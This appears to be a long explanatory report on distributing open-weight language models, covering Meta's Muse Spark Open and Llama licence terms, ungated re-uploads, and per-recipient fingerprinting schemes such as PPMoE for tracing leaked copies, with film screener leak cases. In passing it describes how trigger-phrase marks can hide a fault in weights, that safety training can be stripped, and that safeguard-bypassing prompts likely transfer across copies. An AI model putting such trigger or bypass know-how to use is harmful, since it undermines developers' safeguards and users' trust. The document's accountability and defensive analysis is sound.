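On the same day, Meta announced that it would also publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). It released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by a team at Meta, explains that the company gave the published model more safety training than the version it had been hosting, because people who download it will run it without the protections built into Meta's own services.

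The terms are stricter than Muse Glimmer's. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, sets out the main conditions of the new Muse Model License:

- Developers can adapt the model or include it in their own software without paying.
- A company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months.
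- Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open".
- Military and critical infrastructure uses are forbidden.

Mixpeek, a company that sells search software, lists Muse Spark Open as gated on Hugging Face, but it has no special knowledge of Meta's settings. A gate would fit the licence, since it is a convenient way to make people accept conditions, but Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), does not mention an approval step. According to the announcement, people can also download the weights from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a request on Hugging Face would cover at most one of four official sources.

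Meta's public case for releasing Muse Spark Open depends on the model's behaviour, not on who receives it. In the announcement, Meta cites extra safety training and tests showing that the model met the company's thresholds for release. It does not claim that it will keep the weights away from dangerous people, which is sensible because it cannot verify what applicants tell it. But its case relies heavily on safety training, which anyone with the weights can try to remove.

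Other developers have also kept any real vetting of recipients separate from public release. Thinking Machines released Inkling to everyone, and Z.AI vetted only the early testers of GLM-5.3. It is easier to investigate a handful of partners properly than everyone who requests a model through a public form.

Meta has gone back to withholding the weights of its most capable system, Muse Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company wants Muse Wonder, which it launched shortly before the less advanced Muse Spark Open, to remain proprietary.

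## Why do ungated copies of gated models circulate?

Ungated copies of Llama models circulate mainly because Meta's licences allow it. Anyone who gets the weights through Meta's gate may repost them ungated, as long as they include certain notices. People do this for ordinary reasons, such as sharing a version small enough to run on a laptop, and Meta gets no record of who downloads the new copy.

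Some ungated copies are leaks, while others are allowed by the model's licence. Meta approved LLaMA's recipients one by one in 2023, and whoever posted the torrent broke the terms, but someone who made a torrent of Llama 3.1 today and included the right documents apparently would not. The weights alone don't show whether a copy was leaked, so anybody who finds a model on an unfamiliar site has to read its licence before calling it a leak.

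### What a licensee may pass on

Meta's Llama 3.2 licence gives each licensee the right to copy, modify and distribute the weights. A licensee who passes them on must:

- include a copy of the licence
- include a text file called "Notice" with Meta's copyright line
- display "Built with Llama" prominently, for example on a related website or in the documentation
- put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model they distribute that they trained or improved with Llama
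- obey the law, including trade controls, and Meta's acceptable use policy.

The licence doesn't require licensees who share the weights to ask who the next recipient is, keep a list or set up a gate of their own. The closest duty is in the acceptable use policy, on the page for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, where licensees promise not to use the model for banned purposes or "allow others to use" it for them. That promise could apply to someone who gave the weights to a person they knew was planning a fraud, but it is much harder to apply to someone who posts a file publicly and never learns who took it.

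The licence is also meant to bind people who never saw Meta's form, since it covers anyone who uses or distributes the weights as well as anyone who clicks "I Accept". Meta therefore counts many people as licensees without ever having had their names.

These terms have changed little. Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* shows that Meta dropped a ban on using Llama to improve other companies' language models but left the right to distribute unchanged. For Llama 4, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) lists the same duties to include the licence, display the label and use the name.

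### Why people re-upload models

Many re-uploads exist to save space. A full-size copy, such as *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B* from the fine-tuning software company Unsloth, takes up 16.1 GB because it has about eight billion weights of 16 bits each. Storing each weight in 4 bits makes the model less precise but lets it fit on far more home computers. basecompute's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, a version for Apple machines, comes in 4.2 GB and 7.7 GB sizes.

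Other ungated copies circulate because they save users effort. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*, for example, combines the weights and the program that runs them in a single file that works on six operating systems.

People also publish models they have changed, either by fine-tuning a model or by merging two models' weights. Each new model can become the starting point for another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these family trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and had 146 descendants over several generations, but only 18 of them came directly from IBM's model. If IBM had gated the original and nobody had gated the descendants, the makers of the other 128 could have built them without applying to IBM.

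Some people use ungated copies because they don't want to wait for approval. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, the user with the stalled requests also tried Meta's site and got an error. Another user said Unsloth had posted ungated copies, and the first user decided to use those for the time being.

In all these cases, Meta's list of approved accounts includes, at best, the person who made the copy. Others then download it from that person's page. If the page has no gate, the uploader can see how many downloads there were but not who made them, and so can't help Meta identify the recipients. Copies can also stay available after the original page is gone, as 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found for repackaged versions of modified models.

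### A gated model beside its copies

Positron AI, which makes hardware for running models, gives an unusually clear reason for re-uploading Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B Instruct*. It publishes compressed versions of the model and wanted a fixed copy of the source they came from. The weights in positron-ai's copy are identical to Meta's, and its page shows no access request. Positron included the licence, the acceptable use policy and the notice file, displays "Built with Llama", and lists a checksum for each of the four weight files.

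Few people use Positron's copy, but some re-uploads are popular, such as Unsloth's copies of two of Meta's smallest language models, *Llama 3.2 1B Instruct* and *Llama 3.2 1B*.

| Page on Hugging Face | Gate | Downloads in the previous month | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 1,566,554 | July 2026 |
| positron-ai: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None shown | 421 | August 2026 |
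| Unsloth: Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | None, according to the forum user | 390,823 | August 2026 |
| Unsloth: Llama 3.2 1B | None, according to the forum user | 120,955 | September 2026 |

These comparisons are inexact because Meta's figure is for the raw model, while Positron copied the version trained to follow instructions, and Unsloth's two models are smaller. The counts also don't measure how many people use each model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of how much people use open models, warns that automated software tests and repeated downloads inflate the counts, especially for small models. But a company may download a model once and run it for thousands of customers.

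Still, more than a million downloads a month went through Meta's gate, so the copies haven't made the official page irrelevant. But a single re-uploader can supply hundreds of thousands of downloads that Meta's list of approved accounts doesn't cover.

Repackaged models make up a large share of downloads across Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, counting each user at most once a day per model. Among models less than a year old, three groups that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads in the final year. The largest, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A compressed Llama 3.2 1B from another repackager was among the ten most downloaded models.

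Gated models made up about 3.6% of 2025 downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample of the most popular models. Much of what repackagers convert was never gated, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are mostly helping people avoid gates.

### Do the terms travel with the copies?

A supporter of gates could reply that they were never meant to produce a complete list of holders. The form shows people the licence before they download and gives the developer some contacts it would not have without a gate. If Meta found a dangerous fault in a model, it could write to everyone on its list, including re-uploaders such as Positron, who could post a warning for their own users.

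How well this works for people who use copies depends on whether re-uploaders pass on the terms. Some are careful, and the re-uploader of one little-used copy of Llama 3.1 on Hugging Face even asks visitors to seek approval on Meta's page before using it, though visitors can ignore the request.

A derived model usually keeps the licence label of the model it came from. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 links between a model and one derived from it and found that the licence differed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. Models under the terms of Llama or Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, tended to have descendants labelled with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which have no rules about acceptable use. Yet both Meta and Google require people who share the model to pass on the agreement. The 85% of links with no change is limited evidence that restrictive terms are usually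 passed on, because most models with a stated licence had a permissive one to begin with, and permissive licences are easy to keep.

Licence labels carry over much less reliably when programmers build models into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded any of 9,112 popular models. They compared the licences on 362,424 links between a model and a program, and found conflicts in 35.5%. In 85% of the conflicts, the model had an AI-specific licence and the program had a permissive one.

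That figure probably overstates how often people break licences. When the team applied the European Commission's compatibility rules instead, only 3.2% of the links conflicted. Under the team's own rules, AI licences require a program to include the model's terms. But many programs contain no weights and fetch the model from Hugging Face when they run, and the developers can generally license their own code as they like. The finding that people who obtain these programs often see no sign of the model's restrictions is more secure.

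A later study by much the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset to a model to a program. AI licences survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to program. For example, the licence for StarCoder, a model that writes code, forbids certain uses, but 314 of the 321 programs that use it and have a known licence had dropped the label. The sample covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so the rate for Llama could differ.

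People who share ungated copies may be neglecting the paperwork more than rejecting the restrictions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked models with permissive licences, which mainly require people to keep the licence text and copyright notice. Of 4,077 such models, 95.8% lacked the full text. Only 5.75% of the programs using models with complete notices kept those notices. A developer can use a gate to show people the terms, but can't count on them to pass the terms on.

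### Whom a mark would identify

Suppose Meta had given Marta Kovač, the linguist in Zagreb, an individually marked copy of Llama 3.1. She fine-tunes it on Croatian dialects, gives it a name beginning with "Llama" and uploads it with the licence and notice. Three thousand people download it, and one of them uses it to write fraudulent emails. Investigators seize his computer and recover the mark, which leads to Kovač. She has followed the licence and does not know him.

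The mark has worked, but it identifies the first lawful sharer, not the person who misused the model. It narrows the search, since the fraudster's copy must have come from hers, and Hugging Face might have logs of who visited her page. But if he downloaded someone else's re-upload, those logs may not include him. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often pass between many parties in several countries, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable for harm.

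Tracing marked copies would most often identify the most useful sharers. If Unsloth's copies carried a mark, it would be in hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and anyone who found it in a criminal's files would learn almost nothing about Unsloth. Someone who innocently merges two models descended from different people's copies would also mix their marks, much as colluding attackers would do on purpose.

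Re-uploads would also undo the containment benefit, because everyone who downloads from the same page gets the same variant. Users can currently compare Positron's checksums with those of Meta's files to confirm that nobody has tampered with the weights. If each recipient's file were different, they would lose this check unless Meta published or confirmed the checksum of every copy it issued.

### Which licence terms would have to change

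For a mark to identify the person responsible for a copy, a developer would need to rewrite several parts of a licence like Llama 3.2's:

- **The right to distribute.** Licensees could no longer give the weights to anyone they liked. New users would have to go to the developer for their own copies.
- **Modified models.** The same limit would have to cover compressed, fine-tuned and merged versions, since these could carry the original recipient's mark. People could still publish their changes separately, but not by OpenAssistant's XOR method, which needs everyone to have identical originals. Small add-on files called adapters would probably still work.
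- **Acceptance by use.** The licence could no longer extend to anyone who happens to obtain the weights. It would have to cover only people on the developer's register.
- **Care of the copy.** Licensees would have to keep their copies secure, report losses and leave the marks alone. The Llama 3.2 licence contains none of these duties.
- **Responsibility within companies.** The licensee can be an employer, so the terms would have to settle who answers for a copy that forty engineers use.

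A milder change would let licensees keep sharing but require them to identify each recipient and keep records. Investigators could then trace the mark to Kovač and use her records to find the fraudster. But she would have to check the identities of 3,000 strangers and store their personal details, and any of them who shared the model again would have to do the same for their own recipients. Most hobbyists would presumably stop uploading models under such a rule.

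Meta would also need matching arrangements with the companies that distribute Llama for it, which it says include IBM, Oracle, Dell and many others. Otherwise, any of them could hand out unmarked files.

Standard permissive licences let every recipient redistribute the model, so developers who use them would have to change licences to forbid it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found such licences on 61.4% of the 500 models it examined, while 17.8% had custom licences with rules on use. Developers with custom licences could add restrictions more easily, but only for future models. Under the Llama 3.2 licence, people lose their rights if they sue claiming that the model infringes their intellectual property, and Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks it. But Meta can't withdraw the right to distribute just because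 it has changed its policy.

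## What would it take to give every recipient a different copy?

A developer would need a cheap way to make the copies, a way to deliver and check files that differ between recipients, and an unmarked original that never leaks. Making the copies is now cheap for at least one common type of model, since a research prototype can mark a new one in seconds on a desktop computer. Delivery and checking also have workable solutions, though recipients would have to trust the developer more than they do now. Keeping the original secret is the hardest requirement, because it rules out every model whose weights are already public.

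### What identical files provide

When every copy is identical, Meta can serve Marta Kovač and 100,000 other licensees from one stored master. Re-uploads need little extra storage too. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1.18 million of 5.7 million model files examined on Hugging Face were exact duplicates, often because users had re-uploaded a popular model unchanged. A host can find duplicates by comparing checksums and keep one of each, which would save 0.97 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). If Kovač and a colleague each re-uploaded an individual copy, the checksums would differ and the host would have to treat the copies as separate files.

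Identical files are also quicker to deliver. In 2024, Hugging Face sent downloads through Amazon's CloudFront, a network of more than 400 sites that keep recently requested files close to users (Hugging Face, 2024). The first person in Zagreb to download a model waits for it to come from the main store, and the next can get it from a nearby site. Only Kovač would request Kovač's individual file, so the nearby site wouldn't speed up the download.

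Other companies, such as those that offer Muse Spark Open, can distribute identical files without knowing any secrets. To give a different copy to each recipient, each company would need either copies that Meta had marked in advance, or the unmarked original and the marking software. Every partner with the original would be another place it could leak from.

The developer could replace the public checksum with a separate, signed checksum for each copy. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. Kovač could then confirm that her file came from the developer and arrived intact, but not that it was as safe as everyone else's. If someone at the developer, or a government with power over it, gave her a copy with a hidden fault, the signature would still be valid. At present, a mismatch with everyone else's checksum would expose the change.

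Finally, identical files let one set of tests cover every copy. Meta's safety tests of Muse Spark Open apply to every official download, and an outside researcher who finds a fault knows that every other user has it too. A developer could not run full tests on 100,000 different copies, so it would have to test a sample and show that its marking process changes the model very little.

### Storing copies or making them on request

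If a developer made 100,000 copies of the original LLaMA collection in advance and stored each one separately, at 235,164,838,073 bytes each, they would take up about 23.5 petabytes. Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) reports that the entire site held nearly 45 petabytes in February 2025, across some two million repositories. Hugging Face's *Changelog* lists public storage starting at $12 per terabyte a month, and at that rate the copies would cost about $282,000 a month to store. The listed plans stop at 50 terabytes, so a customer this size would presumably negotiate a price.

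A host can store only one copy of the parts that recipients' files share, but the saving depends on where the marks are. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* describes a system that cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes, computes a checksum for each chunk and stores only the chunks it doesn't already have. One chunk holds about 32,000 weights of 16 bits. If a mark changed one in 10,000 weights, chosen at random, only about 4% of the chunks would stay the same, and the host would have to store nearly the whole model again for each recipient.

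Wang and colleagues' method saves space even when almost every chunk has changed slightly. It compares a modified model with its original bit by bit, using the same XOR operation as OpenAssistant. Fine-tuning mostly changes the last few bits of each weight, so the result is largely zeros and compresses well. Combined with removing duplicates, this shrank a sample of 1,742 models by 49.5%. Marked copies would probably shrink more, because they should differ less from the original than fine-tuned models do.

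Confining the mark to a small part of the model saves much more. PPMoE, a marking scheme that Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, changes only some of a model's attention weights, which help it relate each piece of text to what came before. In OLMoE, the smallest of their test models, these make up roughly 3% of the total. PPMoE would not work on the original LLaMA, which has a different design, but the table includes a 3% mark to show how much a mark of that size would save.

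| How the developer stores 100,000 copies of LLaMA | Space | Cost per month at $12 per terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| A separate file for each person | 23.5 petabytes | $282,000 |
| Separate files, compressed by 49.5% | 11.9 petabytes | $143,000 |
| One shared file, plus an individual 3% for each person | 0.71 petabytes | $8,500 |
| One original, with each copy made on request | 0.00024 petabytes | $3 |

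The last option needs almost no extra storage because the developer keeps only the original, the marking tools and a register of codes. The developer makes Kovač's copy when she asks, and can make the same one again if she loses it. A PPMoE code is four bytes, so the codes for 100,000 people would fit in 400 kilobytes.

A shared file with a small individual part would also solve much of the delivery problem. Kovač could get 97% of the model from any cache or mirror and the remaining 3% from the developer. Her software could check the two parts separately if the developer published checksums for the shared chunks and signed the individual part. Hugging Face's storage system already computes a file's checksum from the checksums of its chunks, and according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026), software can verify the data at each level.

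This would limit where someone could hide a fault in Kovač's copy, but 3% of a model is still enough to hide one. PPMoE itself works by changing that 3% so that the model reacts to secret phrases. The split would also show everyone which weights carry the mark, so the mark would have to survive with its location known.

### The cost of making each copy

Until recently, the computing needed to make the copies was a bigger obstacle than storing them. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes intrinsic fingerprints, which researchers extract from an unmodified model, from invasive ones, which they add by changing the weights. Only invasive fingerprints can tell recipients apart, and many methods add them by training the model a little further. That is acceptable for one mark that proves ownership, but not for 100,000 different marks that each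 need their own training run. *CLMTracing* (2025), which covers models that write computer code, identifies the same problem in earlier methods.

Zhang and colleagues measured the time and storage needed to make different copies of their image classifiers. Training another copy from scratch took 3,800 seconds and 78 megabytes of storage. At that rate, training 100,000 copies of even this small model would take one machine 12 years. Adding decoys to an existing model required no extra training and used two kilobytes per copy, but it added 0.4 milliseconds to each prediction.

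Several newer schemes for language models also try to avoid training each copy separately. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, gives each user a unique key and computes the mark by solving linear equations. PPMoE needs training only once per model, however many people receive it.

### How PPMoE marks a copy

PPMoE works on mixture-of-experts models, a design that many leading developers use. Each layer of such a model includes many small networks called experts, and a component called the router picks a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). OLMoE has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token. The attention weights come before the router, so changing them can change which experts it picks. PPMoE leaves the routers and experts unchanged and adjusts the attention weights until a secret phrase sends a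 token to an expert that would rarely get it otherwise. Which expert gets the token depends on the licensee.

Each licensee has a codeword of 16 symbols, each of which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose Kovač's begins with 3. The developer has a different secret phrase for each position in the codeword, made of odd punctuation or invented words that people are very unlikely to type. When the developer starts a prompt with the phrase for position 1, Kovač's copy sends the prompt's last token to the expert reserved for a 3 in that position. A copy whose codeword begins with 1 would send it to a different expert.

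To set this up, the developer runs the original model on 300 sample prompts and rules out the experts it uses most, which in OLMoE means 16 of the 64 in each marked layer. The developer then reserves one of the remaining experts for each symbol in each position of the codeword. When Liu and colleagues chose experts at random instead, they recovered the complete codeword from only 3 of 50 copies.

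Next, the developer trains an adapter for every combination of symbol and position, which comes to 4 × 16 = 64 adapters. An adapter is a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to a much larger matrix of weights. One of OLMoE's attention matrices has about 4.2 million weights, while its adapter has 65,536. Training pushes each adapter to send its own phrase to the right expert, and penalises changes to the model's behaviour on ordinary text or on another position's phrase.

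Adapters that work individually can interfere with one another when 16 are combined in the same model. Every second training step therefore trains 16 randomly chosen adapters together, one for each position. Without these joint steps, Liu and colleagues recovered the complete codeword from only 25 of 50 copies.

The developer can now make Kovač's copy without any more training. It selects the 16 adapters that match her codeword and adds them to each attention matrix, up to the deepest layer that carries part of the mark:

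*W′* = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × (*B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂ + … + *B*₁₆*A*₁₆)

Here *W* is the original matrix and *W′* is Kovač's version. *B*₁*A*₁ is the adapter for the symbol in position 1 of her codeword, *B*₂*A*₂ is the one for position 2, and so on. The fraction *α*/*r* sets the strength of the change and was 2 in the experiments. *W′* has the same dimensions as *W*, so Kovač's copy is the same size as the original, runs at the same speed and works with the same software.

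Using 4 symbols and 16 positions gives 4¹⁶ possible codewords, or about 4.3 billion. The developer uses a type of code designed to resist averaging, picking codewords at random and rejecting duplicates.

If a copy leaks, the developer can read the codeword in three ways:

- **From the routing.** It runs the leaked model with each secret phrase and looks at which experts the router picks.
- **From the weights.** It subtracts the original attention weights from the leaked ones and calculates which combination of the 64 adapters explains the difference.
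- **From the answers.** If somebody is offering the model as an online service and the developer can't get the weights, it sends prompts containing the phrases. It then builds candidate copies with different codewords and finds the one that best predicts the answers.

### Test results

Liu and colleagues tested PPMoE on five models with between 6.9 and 30.5 billion weights, including versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 4. In the main test they made 50 copies of each model and read every symbol correctly, both from the routing and from the weights. The test on the weights scored each adapter from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The adapters in a copy scored above 0.9998 and the others about 0.0001.

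Liu and colleagues also tested pools of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 licensees, and identified every copy in ten rounds. None of the copies had been modified. The 4.3 billion codewords are a theoretical capacity, and the largest pool they tested had 10,000 licensees.

Reading the mark from answers alone was slightly less reliable. The test used 16 copies of each model, with 128 prompts per copy, and was repeated with three collections of text. In the worst combination of model and text, 98.8% of the symbols were read correctly. Of 240 attempts, 234 (97.5%) recovered the entire codeword, rising to 239 when the service also revealed the probabilities of possible next tokens.

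Training the adapters on a single data-centre chip took 1.3 hours for OLMoE and 2.1 hours for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion weights. Each new copy then took 0.6 seconds for OLMoE and 3.2 seconds for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on a desktop processor. These times probably cover just the arithmetic, because OLMoE is about 14 gigabytes and would usually take longer than 0.6 seconds to write to a disk. Even so, a developer could make 10,000 marked versions of OLMoE's attention weights in under two hours. The time and hardware needed for a much larger model are less certain. Muse Spark Open, for example, has 816 billion weights, about 27 times as many as the largest model in the tests.

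The marks had a small but real effect on quality. Liu and colleagues gave three copies of each model tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and reading comprehension. On average, the copies kept 96.9% of the original's accuracy. Some of the losses were larger:

| Model and test | Original score | Marked copies |
|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, programming | 55.8 | 49.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, reading comprehension | 45.7 | 38.3 |
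| Qwen3, mathematics | 86.6 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3, reading comprehension | 63.8 | 67.3 |

In the last row, marked copies sometimes did better, so part of the variation may be chance. But the tests covered only three of 4.3 billion possible copies, and none measured whether a copy still refused dangerous requests. A developer would want to check refusals before telling regulators or customers that its safety results apply to every licensee's copy.

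### Keeping the original secret

Liu and colleagues assume that the developer never releases the unmarked model, the secret phrases or the adapters. The first assumption is the most demanding. If the unmarked model leaked, people could use it instead of a marked copy. They could also subtract it from a marked copy, as the developer does, to find exactly what the developer had changed.

All five models tested are already public, so their developers can no longer use PPMoE on them, but this does not weaken the results.

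Making copies on request would put the original at greater risk. A server that marks a copy whenever Kovač clicks a button needs access to the original and the adapters, so someone who broke into it could take both. Today, the download server holds only the identical file that licensees already have. It would be safer to make copies in batches on a computer with no internet connection and move only the marked ones to the download server. This would be less convenient for the developer, but it would make the original much harder to steal. For 10,000 copies of OLMoE, the parts that differ between copies would take up about four terabytes, which is cheap to store.

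The other main assumption is that the adversary lacks the computing power to train an equivalent model or to carry out large-scale distillation (training a new model to imitate the old one). Liu and colleagues argue that doing so would cost about as much as developing a model honestly, so a thief would gain nothing. This is reasonable for a hobbyist or a small company that wants to avoid paying for a licence. It is less convincing for a government or a large rival, which might already have the computers and care more about staying unidentified than about saving money.

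### Whether attacks would still carry over

PPMoE would identify a recipient, but an attack developed on one copy would probably still work on another. Liu and colleagues did not test this, but all the copies have the same experts and routers, and the training penalises any change in how the model handles ordinary text. On prompts without a secret phrase, a marked copy's routers picked between 93.6% and 95.5% of the same experts as the original's. Someone who found a prompt that got past the safeguards in Kovač's copy could reasonably expect it to work on her colleague's.

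Research on image classifiers suggests that small differences between copies are not enough to stop an attack on one from working on another. Many attacks repeatedly alter an image in whichever direction increases the model's error fastest. Zhang and colleagues found that their best decoys made these directions almost unrelated from one copy to the next. In one test on pictures of animals and vehicles, only 2.5% of the altered images that fooled one copy also fooled another. With a weaker type of decoy, the copies still differed, but 47.7% of the images worked on both.

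To keep an attack that works on one copy from working on the others, a developer would have to make copies that respond differently to the same attack, whereas PPMoE tries to make them respond the same way to everything except the secret phrases. Copies with different weaknesses would also be harder to test, because a sample's resistance to an attack would be weaker evidence that the rest would resist it.

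## Can a leaked copy be traced to a responsible person?

A developer could sometimes trace a leaked copy to a responsible person, but not with the mark alone. The mark only matches the copy to a name in the developer's records, so investigators still have to check logs, examine computers and interview people to find out who leaked it. Film studios have traced leaked copies sent to award voters this way, and courts have punished some of the people responsible. The closest public case for a language model is a leak from the French company Mistral in January 2024, but Mistral has not said whether a mark helped it find the source.

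### From the file to a person

To hold someone accountable for a leak, a developer has to:

1. obtain the leaked copy
2. read its mark
3. look up which recipient it issued that mark to
4. connect that record to a real person
5. show that this person leaked the copy.

Suppose the leaked copy is the one issued to Marta Kovač, the linguist in Zagreb. The developer may never see the file, because whoever has it could keep it on a private server and sell access to the model. The developer would then have to read the mark from the model's answers, and the server's operator could block any prompts that looked like tests.

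The lookup depends on an accurate register. If the software had swapped two entries, the developer would read the mark correctly but accuse the wrong person.

Connecting the record to a person is harder when nobody has verified the name. An invented name identifies nobody, and an applicant who gives another researcher's name and university directs suspicion at an innocent person. People also share accounts. If a ten-person research group saves one member's access token in a script that everybody runs, the server will log all their downloads under that member's account.

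### Reading the mark in a modified copy

People start compressing and fine-tuning a leaked model within days. Many older marks, which are fixed, odd replies that the model has learned to give to secret phrases, don't survive this. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues found in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) that compression, fine-tuning or even a changed system prompt often reduced detection to zero.

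Gloaguen and colleagues' own method spreads the mark over a whole subject. They trained models to favour certain words slightly when writing in French, with a secret key determining which words. The mark is hard to detect in one answer, but across 1,000 answers the favoured words appear too often to be chance. The researchers detected the mark in all 25 ordinary settings they tried and against five deliberate attacks. But they designed the mark to show whose model it is, and marking each recipient's copy this way would apparently take a separate training run.

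A developer that has the leaked file can also look for marks in the weights, which have generally lasted better. Casper and colleagues still listed durable marks as an open problem in 2026. Even the sturdier methods can fail after distillation or a combination of changes, and researchers have no standard test for changes made in sequence, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. No method for tracking copies appears in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, although a developer could use one without reporting it.

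### Matching an innocent person

Even a very accurate test can produce an innocent match when a developer runs it against a long list of people. Suppose there are 100,000 licensees, and each innocent one has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing to match the leaked copy. The test correctly clears any one of them with probability 0.999999. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one innocent match is:

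1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5%

A false match matters more when the leaked copy has no readable mark. If the mark is readable, the leaker will match too, and the developer may have two names to investigate. If someone has removed the mark, or the file came from the unmarked original, only innocent people can match.

Suppose there are 1,000 leaks, and half have no readable mark. In the 500 with a readable mark, the developer would find the right name, sometimes along with an innocent one. In about 48 of the other 500, it would find only innocent names. So about 9% of the searches that produced a name (48 out of 548) would miss the right one.

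The same test is much stronger evidence against someone the developer already suspects. If a tip had led to Kovač and the developer had tested only for her mark, the chance of a false match would have been one in a million. That figure does not apply if the developer finds her name by searching the whole register.

Damaged marks make the problem worse, because the developer has to decide how many errors to tolerate. PPMoE, for example, uses a codeword of 16 symbols with four possible values each. If the developer requires an exact match, a random reading has about a 1 in 43,000 chance of matching at least one of 100,000 licensees. The chance rises to 2.6% if the developer accepts up to two wrong symbols, and to 31% with up to three. A longer codeword would allow more errors at the same risk.

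### Film screeners and the people who received them

Film studios send early copies of films, called screeners, to people who vote on awards. For more than 20 years, investigators have used marks unique to each copy to trace leaked screeners to named recipients.

The 2004 awards season had 5,803 eligible Oscar voters, according to TV Tech's *Oscar screener of top movie found on Internet*. The Academy required them to promise in writing not to copy their screeners or give them away, and about 80% returned the form. Studios also sent screeners to thousands of voters for other awards. When *Something's Gotta Give* appeared online, visible and hidden marks identified the tape as the one sent to the actor Carmine Caridi.

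Caridi said he had given his screeners to an acquaintance, Russell Sprague, who put the films online without Caridi's knowledge, according to Rotten Tomatoes' *Former Academy Member Fined $600K* (2004). The FBI said Caridi had admitted sending tapes to Sprague, Today reported. The marks identified Caridi as the recipient, but establishing what happened to the tapes next took other evidence.

The Academy expelled a member it declined to name, who was widely reported to be Caridi. Two studios sued Caridi and Sprague, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Actor, Friend Sued Over ‘Screener’ Piracy*. A judge ordered Caridi to pay $300,000 over two films, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004), and he owed the two studios more than $600,000 in total, including legal fees. Sprague pleaded guilty to a criminal charge.

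Later cases were harder, often because the recipient worked in an organisation. In 2015 the FBI traced a leaked copy of *The Hateful Eight* to Andrew Kosove, joint head of the film company Alcon Entertainment. Engadget's *Leaked 'Hateful Eight' DVD screener linked to Hollywood exec* (2015) reported that an office assistant had signed for the disc and that Kosove said he had never touched it. In TheWrap's *FBI Traces Pirated ‘Hateful Eight’ Screener to Alcon Executive*, he also denied knowing that it had been delivered. The FBI still had to find out who had handled the disc, and Techdirt's *Hateful Eight Pirated From The Inside, Widely Available* reported that agents were visiting Alcon's offices to do so.

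The same winter, a mark in leaked copies of *Creed* and *In the Heart of the Sea* led Warner Bros. to a client of the talent agency Innovative Artists, but the studio accused the agency instead. According to Courthouse News's account of the lawsuit, the agency was supposed to forward the discs but removed their copy protection, put the films in a shared online folder and gave access to managers, relatives and friends. A log showed that more than 20 users had downloaded the films in five days. The agency apologised for sharing them but said the practice was common in Hollywood. The two sides settled, according to MediaPost's *Warner Bros Settles With Talent Agency Over Leaked DVD Screeners*.

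Theft can also make an honest recipient look guilty. William Morarity took screeners of two films without permission while working on a studio lot, then uploaded them from home. A judge sentenced him to eight months' home detention and ordered him to pay $1.12 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lancaster Man Sentenced and Ordered to Pay More Than $1 Million*. An individual mark on a stolen disc would identify the intended recipient rather than the thief. In the same way, a mark in a model stolen from Kovač's laptop would identify her.

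### Evidence needed before an accusation

If a mark matched Kovač, the developer should first check the match. It could ask an outside expert, who hadn't been told whom the developer suspected, to repeat the test and to run it on unmarked models that had gone through similar changes. A second, independent mark would help too. The developer would also need a register that nobody could have altered after the leak.

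The download logs might clear the recipient. If the model appeared online on Monday and her account first downloaded it on Wednesday, she was not the source. If her account downloaded it before it appeared online, the developer would have to establish that the account was hers and find out who else could have opened the files. That includes the developer's own staff, especially if the developer can regenerate her copy at any time.

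Finally, the developer would need evidence connecting Kovač to the leak itself, such as the account that posted the files, records on her computer or an admission. It can examine its own logs, but it would usually need cooperation from Kovač, her university or a hosting company to get other evidence. Until then, it would be reasonable to ask her for an explanation or pause her access to new models, but not to name her publicly.

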